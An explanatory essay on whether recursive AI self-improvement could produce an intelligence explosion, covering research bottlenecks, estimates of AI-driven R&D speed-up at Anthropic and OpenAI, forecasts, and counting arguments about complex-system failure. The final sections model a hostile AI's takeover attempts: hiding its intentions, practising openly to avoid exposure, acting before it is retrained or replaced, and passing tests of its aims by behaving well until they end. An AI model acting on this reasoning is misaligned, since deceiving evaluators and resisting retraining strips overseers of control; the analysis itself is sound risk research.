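These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, and few researchers have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM. The 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in the trend. The broader finding is less so, since the Transformer and the new rule still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the trends was made 25 per cent larger or smaller.

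Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stayed constant. That would halve *r*, the returns to software research, and could "very plausibly" block the explosion. But Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of *r* from 3 to 1.7 for a similar reason, so applying the whole reduction again would partly double-count it. Halving their original estimate of 3 instead would lower their final figure from 1.2 to about 1.1, barely above the threshold of 1.

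The same history may still be compatible with an explosion. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so researchers had every reason to look for methods that would work better on bigger machines. If chips became scarce relative to AI researchers, they could look for other kinds of improvement, and Chan and colleagues list a shift to approaches that rely less on compute among the possible ways around the bottleneck. This is conjecture so far. Many academics have always had little compute and therefore good reason to look for such methods, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for small training runs improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Better hardware would have produced a gain of about 32-fold over the same time.

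### The length of a training run

A full training run can take three months or more, and researchers cannot learn from a model before it exists, however many of them there are. Eth and Davidson reply in their report for Forethought that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run.

Suppose each generation of AI doubles training efficiency, and a company splits the gain equally between shorter runs and better models. Each run then takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first run takes three months, the next three take 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If no run can be shorter than two weeks, 12 runs fit into the first year, compared with four if every run took three months.

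This reply holds only while efficiency keeps improving quickly, and any gain used for speed can't also be used for capability. Companies can also keep training an existing model instead of starting from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go. Because some steps must happen in sequence and chips can only run so fast, generation times will still reach the minimum that Ord expects, though that minimum is probably well below three months.

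### Better data or better algorithms

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" comes from better training data. Forecasters usually use the term for whatever recent progress remains after they subtract the effect of growing computing power.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. They compared the effects of changes in model design since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with those of better text collections. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, openly available collections drew on the whole internet and used trained filters to predict which pages would help a model most. Better data brought most of the gain, though Patel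 and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered much less.

Their result seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most progress to the Transformer. But GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so a comparison that starts in 2019 leaves out the biggest design change. Gundlach and colleagues also found only modest gains from the later design changes they tested, and they ran no experiments on data. Both explanations may therefore be largely right for different periods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers both possible and warns that some estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten under different assumptions.

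If much of AI's progress has come from better data, the loop may lose an easy source of progress. Companies have improved their data by filtering human writing and paying experts for demonstrations. Chan and colleagues project that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them.

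Forethought thinks these problems will slow an explosion without stopping it. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have to create better examples itself, either by thinking for longer or by setting itself hard problems whose answers it can check. It will also have no tutorials or programs to learn from when an AI has just invented a technique, whereas millions now show how a Transformer works.

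The argument is that these handicaps make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose successive doublings of software take 4, 3 and 2.25 months, each three-quarters as long as the last. If every doubling takes 50 per cent longer, they take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months. Progress is slower, but it still accelerates because each doubling still takes three-quarters as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

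The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by a third with each doubling, every doubling would take as long as the one before, and acceleration would stop. Forethought's assumption is most convincing for AI research itself, where a system can test a change and see the result quickly. Forethought accepts that data problems might also significantly postpone the automation of AI research if skills learned on one set of tasks continue to transfer poorly to others.

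### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI could become much better at AI research without improving nearly as fast at everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind. AI's progress could therefore accelerate in code, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, but remain slow in running a business or judging a legal strategy.

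The growth rate of AI's broad ability is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the share of that growth that carries over to other work. If efficiency growth rises from 20 to 40 per cent a year but the share falls from a half to a quarter, broad ability still grows by 10 per cent a year, and people outside the AI companies see no acceleration. This could happen if AI had enough data to surpass people at optimising algorithms but not at most practical work.

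Forethought doubts that the gap would last. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, DeepMind's AlphaZero, can train a network to master either game. Similarly, AI researchers might develop a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, and then apply it to other jobs. This gives good reason to expect some spread beyond AI research. But chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero's success is weaker evidence about work in which nobody knows for months whether a decision was right.

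Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computation, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold improvement in that process lowers the total only to 50.5, and no further improvement in it can bring the total below 50. Progress is fast at first, then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process too.

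A spurt can also end because a process has little room left to improve. If the programs that run calculations on the chips already use 50 per cent of the available computing power, perfecting them can at most double the output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most where results are cheap to verify, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Several months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting intelligence explosion, especially if most of the gains came from work that is cheap to verify.

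### Why the experts at CSET's workshop disagreed

CSET held a closed workshop in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Among participants with strong views, one group expected rapid automation leading to systems far beyond human ability. The other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important tasks.

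They often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined that each new AI would overcome the obstacles that had held back the last, until research went 1,000 times as fast. Others expected the process to stall early because the scientific gains would be too small to sustain it, or thought that a few human tasks would always limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. CSET also describes an "expanding pie", in which every advance creates new kinds of work that only people can do, so research might move very quickly and still depend on people.

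The same evidence can fit several of these views. In 2025, AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could attribute this to limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. Rising automation is just as ambiguous, because companies may be automating the easiest tasks first. CSET concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance.

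If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work that AI couldn't do, the expanding pie would become more likely. If automation moved steadily from coding to running experiments, and then to choosing research directions, the idea of a permanent human bottleneck would be harder to defend.

### What would prevent a fast takeoff and what would delay it

A limit merely delays the loop if it makes each step harder by the same proportion, or if AI can keep reducing it. But if the limit tightens as everything else improves, it prevents lasting acceleration.

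| Limit | Would only delay a fast takeoff if | Could prevent one if |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks left to people | AI soon learns most of them | More than about a third of the work stays at human speed |
| Chips for experiments | AI learns from ever smaller tests | New ideas need tests close to full size |
| Methods that depend on scale | Good methods for a fixed stock of chips remain undiscovered | Most further gains need larger training runs |
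| Training time | Companies can shorten runs or keep improving existing models | Every generation takes months and brings only a modest gain |
| Data | AI can create and check its own examples | Each advance depends on new data that takes months to collect |

Limits on computing power are the most likely to prevent an explosion through software alone, because that loop would get no new chips. Data and training time seem more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it, at least within AI research. The tasks left to people are the hardest limit to judge, because it depends on AI abilities that nobody can yet measure well.

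A shortage of chips would slow progress but not stop it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the number of experiments could keep rising even if experiments and labour were perfect complements. A shortage would also matter less if a different kind of AI needed far less computation, as Byrnes expects.

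Delays can matter too. If data problems doubled the length of an eight-month explosion, governments and companies would have 16 months to respond.

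## How strong the loop is now, and what forecasters expect

AI systems already do part of AI research, so researchers can try to estimate the loop's strength from what is happening inside AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026 by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, gave a rough estimate that the loop was still too weak to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but seemed to be getting stronger.

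### The 15 per cent threshold

For acceleration to sustain itself, each gain in AI capability must speed up research by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, much like *r* in the earlier models. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. The number of researchers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

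For the last factor, they compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them, and found that doubling the computing power adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since it lets the same chips do twice as much useful training. The formula uses natural logarithms, and the natural log of 2 is about 0.69, so this factor is 4.5 / 0.69, or about 6.5.

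Nobody has measured the middle factor well, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would need to be. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would also double research effort, which is just enough to keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

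They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. When the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to

ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 ≈ 0.087

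or about 9 per cent per point. The product of the three factors is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. To reach 1, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

The comparison is loose because the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The growth of algorithmic efficiency is a bigger source of uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of it, and the table shows the results of using them instead.

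| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Product with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

The tenfold estimate covers every stage of a model's development, while the threefold one covers only pretraining. Combining the tenfold estimate with the same staff survey would put the loop above the threshold. But now that companies run so many coding agents, research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research. The product could easily be double 0.56, or half of it.

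### How much AI speeds up researchers

The fourfold uplift is probably an overestimate. It is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, reported by gentic.news, and people find it hard to judge how much a tool has helped them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that the results were little help in judging the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers are poorly calibrated. METR's survey of technical workers in various jobs found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain, spread over 16 ECI points, would be only about 4 per cent per point.

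Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That gain works out to 3 per cent per ECI point, which lowers the product to 0.19.

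Code output is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa tried to convert this into a gain in research, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his method. A reader of his post points out that if coding used to take half of researchers' time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that engineers now write a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before.

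OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, according to *Research acceleration*, an update on its internal use of the agents. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. In a separate question, the median answer was 30 per cent of the team's computing power, which implies a gain of about 1.4 times by the same reasoning. These trades were hypothetical, but having to name a sacrifice probably discourages exaggeration.

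### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point is rising. Suppose the first eight points after Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not raise researchers' productivity, and the next eight quadrupled it. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last eight would have added about 17 per cent (ln 4 / 8), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is likely to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

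AI is also getting better at work that involves some judgement. Anthropic compared the next steps its models and its researchers chose in real research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on it rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. But progress has been uneven. In some tests, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but usually failed at complex debugging.

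By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were claiming much larger gains. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken literally, these answers would put the loop at the 15 per cent threshold if the internal model was 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, and above it if the lead was smaller.

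Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considers the answers very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

Some of the recent gains also can't be repeated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now above 1 per cent, it can't grow another 100-fold. A company that moves chips to its agents gets a burst of research, which can look like a strengthening loop even though part of the gain comes from a one-time change.

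### What the companies measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research its models do. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

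Anthropic estimated from internal work records, including Slack messages, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The share of work Claude does is only a rough guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because the 26 per cent may include tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, but the company's progress has sped up by far less than 30,000 times.

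Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that outsiders have no standard way to check the index, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The company also has an interest in the result. A high figure could impress investors before its planned stock market listing and would support its calls for the industry to slow down, while a low figure would make its models look safer.

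OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's later figures show that the agents still often need help. From March to October, their estimated success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

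These are large gains for seven months, but an assistant that fails at about two-thirds of day-long tasks needs a lot of supervision. OpenAI, which publicly aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also chose the tasks and estimated the success rates itself. Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Perplexity would be easier to define than success at research, but it would be a poor measure of how AI affects researchers' work.

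*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much work companies have automated. It proposes metrics that would also show whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether people can still oversee the work. For now, almost all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release, as CSET pointed out in January 2026.

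### METR's investigation of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the redacted report mentioned earlier, provides the most independent evidence. It found that the pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing scores of released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

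METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace.

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have sped up by more than the overall score did. As an illustration, suppose Anthropic's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold, roughly the industry averages. For ECI to grow 1.9 times as fast, efficiency would now have to grow about 28-fold a year, which means about three times as many doublings. That speed-up would be within the range of 2 to 32 times that Davidson and Houlden assumed for full automation, even though people were still directing Anthropic's research.

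The pace could also double with the loop still below the threshold. If each gain leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, an initial gain grows to 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …, or about 2.3 times its original size. Such a loop amplifies the effect of hiring more people and buying more chips, but progress would slow if the company stopped doing either.

The estimated acceleration depends on the method. Lorica reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

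Anthropic's estimates are somewhat lower but have been rising. In September, the system card (a report that a company publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz notes, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that the size of the speed-up was hard to pin down.

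Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it might help other developers go faster. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also disagreed with Anthropic's public risk report from August, which it said understated the acceleration.

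METR and Anthropic also differ over how serious the acceleration was in the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that by her reading Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

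METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears most directly on the loop's limits, but METR is not confident in it, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### What forecasters expect

METR ran a small forecasting study in August 2025, before most of this evidence existed. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The experts' median answer was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

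If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Tripling its exponential growth rate would multiply effective compute by 12³, or about 1,700, every year. If each one-unit increase in the natural log of effective compute adds 6.5 ECI points, AI would gain about 48 points a year, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

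This forecast is about the rapid rise in capability at the start of the chain, whatever its cause. METR's later finding is a reason to raise both probabilities, since one leading company seems to have covered a good part of the distance within about a year. But the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, so the finding is a weaker reason than it first appears.

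Some individual forecasts have also proved too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which automated research leads to superintelligence. He says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data from one company can't support a date that precise. He accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

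In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. His forecast and OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 concern whether AI can close the research loop and work reliably on long projects. Neither implies that progress would then be fast, since a system could take a year to build its successor. Both come from companies trying to build such systems.

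*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest account of researchers' reasoning. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally carries out whole research projects. Their predictions diverged after that point. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, although participants generally agreed that recursive improvement was possible.

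That difference may arise partly because company researchers can see unreleased models and internal results, and partly because they joined already expecting rapid progress. The sample can't settle which matters more. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed to take part. They recruited ten of the 25 through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, so the group probably takes an intelligence explosion more seriously than AI researchers in general do.

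A company that builds AI able to do research might gain a lead over its rivals by not releasing it. Of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such AI for internal use, and only four expected them to release it. The most common reason given for keeping it internal was that release would help competitors. Others said that chips are scarce, and that a company might profit more from using them for its own research than for serving customers. Those who expected public release said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. Anthropic has models it has not released, so some delay between internal use and release already exists, but this doesn't show how long companies would maintain one.

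All these forecasts also depend on whether companies choose to go as fast as they can. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next leading model to January 2027. Anthropic has also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. If every generation had to wait that long, the loop could go through at most four to six generations a year, however much each one sped up the research.

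## The argument that complex systems have more ways to fail than to succeed

Even a very fast research loop leads to a dangerous takeoff only if the systems it produces can carry out long and complex undertakings. Many sceptics doubt that they could, because complicated things usually go wrong. Most random changes to a working engine or program make it worse, and nearly all random arrangements of its parts would do nothing useful. An argument that an outcome is unlikely because few of the possible arrangements produce it is a counting argument. Applied to takeoff, it runs roughly as follows:

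- Premise: only a tiny share of the possible ways to arrange a complex system make it work.
- Premise: a newly built AGI is a complex system, and so are an AI that has rewritten itself and an elaborate plan to overpower humanity.
- Conclusion: the early ones will almost certainly fail.
- Further conclusion: people will see these failures, so they will have a warning and time to respond.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook (2000) argues that complex systems such as those in healthcare, transport and power generation always contain flaws. Removing every flaw would cost too much, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones could contribute to an accident. The flaws also keep changing as technology and working practices change.

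But Cook adds that these systems usually succeed, even though they run "as broken systems". Backups and layers of defence stop most small failures from spreading, and the people in charge notice problems and adapt. A catastrophe requires several failures to combine. An AGI with many bugs might therefore still work well, as a hospital with many faults usually does, as long as something catches its mistakes before they combine.

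### New designs, self-modification and plans

The argument is much stronger against a takeover plan than against a new design, because a plan is harder to test.

Sceptics argue that every complex program has bugs and every human mind has blind spots, so a new AGI will probably have both. Its developers will fix the flaws that affect the work they built it for and leave many of the others. A chess champion can hold absurd political beliefs without losing a game. Similarly, an AI that runs a laboratory well could be hopeless at taking over the world.

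Another version of the argument is that, to defeat all human opposition, an AI might have to be outstanding at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and several other things. If one agent in a thousand reached the required level in each of eight fields, and the abilities were independent, only one in 10²⁴ would reach it in all eight. But the abilities of general-purpose AI tend to rise together. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at most tasks, whereas a person who studies law for a year doesn't become a better engineer. Companies also want AI that can run large organisations, which takes many of the same skills as gaining power.

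*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that even the most capable AI may sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that such errors don't by themselves show that it lacks great general intelligence. The paper also warns that an excellent result on one type of test doesn't show that an AI has broad abilities.

Bugs in new designs are a weak objection to the research loop, because a company can discard a failed model and train another. Failures would slow the loop, but estimates of the returns to research already reflect this slowdown, because past researchers also ran many failed experiments.

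An AI that modifies itself might break something it depends on. Suppose it makes 50 changes, each with a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw. The chance that all 50 are sound is 36 per cent. If tests catch 19 out of 20 flawed changes and the AI discards them, the chance that no serious flaw gets through rises to 95 per cent. The AI can also try each change on a copy and keep the old version in case the new one fails.

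Sceptics reply that a flawed AI would also be a flawed tester. If it were completely certain of something false, it would explain away any evidence against it and could pass the error on to its successors. This is a serious problem for beliefs that nothing outside the AI can test, but less serious for much of AI research, where results such as a program's speed don't depend on what its designer believes.

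Cook argues that changes that eliminate common, minor failures can create rare, severe ones that are difficult to foresee. Because these failures are rare, people may make several more changes before an accident happens, which makes it hard to tell which change contributed. A fast research loop would involve many changes in a short time, so such flaws could build up before humans or AIs had enough experience to find them.

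A takeover plan faces the greatest difficulty because an AI can't rehearse the whole plan on a copy of the world, many steps may need physical trial and error, and people will try to stop it once they notice.

### Long chains and second tries

If a plan has 100 steps and any failure ruins it, a 99 per cent success rate per step gives the whole plan a 37 per cent chance of working (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 90 per cent per step, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. By this reasoning, any long plan looks hopeless unless the planner is almost perfect.

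Being able to retry failed steps makes the plan much more likely to succeed, even if the AI is no more skilful. Suppose the AI succeeds at a step 90 per cent of the time, notices every failure, and can try each step up to three times. All three tries at a step fail only once in a thousand cases, so the 100-step plan succeeds about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

The benefit depends heavily on the AI noticing failures. In the table, the AI again has up to three tries at each step but repeats a step only if it notices that something went wrong.

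| Share of failures the AI notices | Chance that all 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| 99% | 81% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| None | 0.003% |

An AI that overlooks one in ten of its mistakes is much less reliable over a long plan than one that overlooks one in a hundred, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

Retrying also helps only if the next attempt might succeed. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of being beyond the AI's abilities, there is a 63 per cent chance that a 100-step plan contains at least one such step, and the AI would have to find another route. People often do this, which is one reason large projects succeed more often than a fixed list of steps would suggest. A good planner also leaves slack in the schedule and avoids steps whose results it can't check.

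### Finding a design that works

The rarity of good designs matters less if someone can search through many candidates. Suppose one design in a million works, and an automated system tests ten million, of which about ten work. If the test passes every working design but also wrongly passes one bad design in ten thousand, about 1,000 bad designs will pass, and only about 1 per cent of the designs that pass will work.

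A second test with the same error rate, but independent of the first, would pass the ten working designs and an average of only 0.1 bad designs. About 99 per cent of the designs that passed both tests would then work, even though working designs are as rare as before. If the second test missed the same faults as the first, it would remove no bad designs, and the figure would stay at 1 per cent. The share of passing designs that work therefore depends on the quality and independence of the tests.

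Critics of the counting argument point out that it seems to prove too much. Almost every possible string of characters is gibberish and almost every possible program crashes, yet people write books and software. They do this by building on what already makes sense, and by rereading and correcting their work, rather than by choosing characters at random.

A guessing game shows how much feedback helps. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. A guesser who learns after each guess whether a particular character is right needs at most 27 guesses per character, or 2,700 in total. A guesser who learns only whether the whole string is right faces the same number of wrong answers but would need far longer than the age of the universe.

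AI development is much closer to the first kind of search. Training adjusts a model by small amounts based on how well it performs, and developers start the next model from methods that worked for the last one. The problem is harder when a project gives no useful feedback until it is complete. Engineers learned to build safe bridges and aircraft partly from those that failed, which isn't possible when a plan has to work the first time.

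### Attempts that nobody can repeat

Even if each attempt to seize power will probably fail, only one has to succeed. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 63 per cent. Sceptics who imagine a single clumsy AI may therefore underestimate the danger from a long series of them. If a failed attempt leaves the world much as it was, companies will go on to build a more capable AI.

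However, a hostile AI can't freely repeat a covert attempt, because a failure may expose it. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads people to find the AI and shut it down. If the AI keeps trying until one of these happens, and neither probability changes, its total chance of success is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

With *s* at 1 per cent, the AI eventually succeeds 50 per cent of the time if one failure in a hundred exposes it, 9 per cent if one in ten does, and 2 per cent if half do. After detecting a failure, people could also block the method the AI used, monitor other systems more closely and spend more on safety, which would lower *s* and raise *d* for every later attempt. Sceptics think repeated warnings of this kind could raise the difficulty of a takeover faster than AI's ability grows.

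An AI can avoid some of this risk by practising openly. Finding weaknesses in software, persuading customers and managing a supply chain are ordinary jobs, and an AI can fail at them without revealing hostile intent. Only the combination of these skills would be new. The AI could also wait until its chance of success was high, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its intentions.

If the AI waits, its developers may replace or retrain it, or another AI with different aims may overtake it. An AI that gives itself a 10 per cent chance of success today might therefore act anyway if it expects to have none next year. Most such attempts would fail, and they would give people an early warning, but a warning helps only if people have time to act on it. Eighteen months might be long enough to secure data centres and agree on rules, but in a three-month takeoff, the next and more capable attempt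 could come before people had finished investigating the first.

### The same argument about harmful plans

People who expect disaster from AI also argue by counting possibilities. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from April 2023, considers a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. It concludes that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Anyone who can reach such a goal has the knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats, and humans are both a source of materials and a potential threat.

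One can again reply that developers don't pick plans or AI systems at random, and that they reject the ones that behave badly just as they reject the ones that don't work. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* anticipates this reply and argues that developers don't have enough control, because they can shape only an AI's behaviour, and many different inner workings could produce the behaviour they reward. It concludes that the results of training would resemble random plans more than plans that wise and well-meaning people would write.

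If selection can find working designs despite their rarity, it might also find safe ones despite theirs. But it may be less reliable at finding safe designs, because a test of aims is easier to cheat than a test of ability. An AI with hostile aims can behave well until the test is over, but it can't prove a theorem by pretending.

Good aims could be much harder to select for than competence if they are harder to test. Suppose one design in a thousand is competent and one in a thousand has good aims. If a test of competence wrongly passes one incompetent design in ten thousand, about 91 per cent of the designs that pass will be competent. If a test of aims wrongly passes one bad design in ten, only about 1 per cent of those that pass will have good aims. These numbers are invented, and good aims may be far more common than that, since current AI learns from human writing and developers train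 it to be helpful. But the example shows that the arguments that most designs are incompetent and that most have bad aims can deserve different answers.

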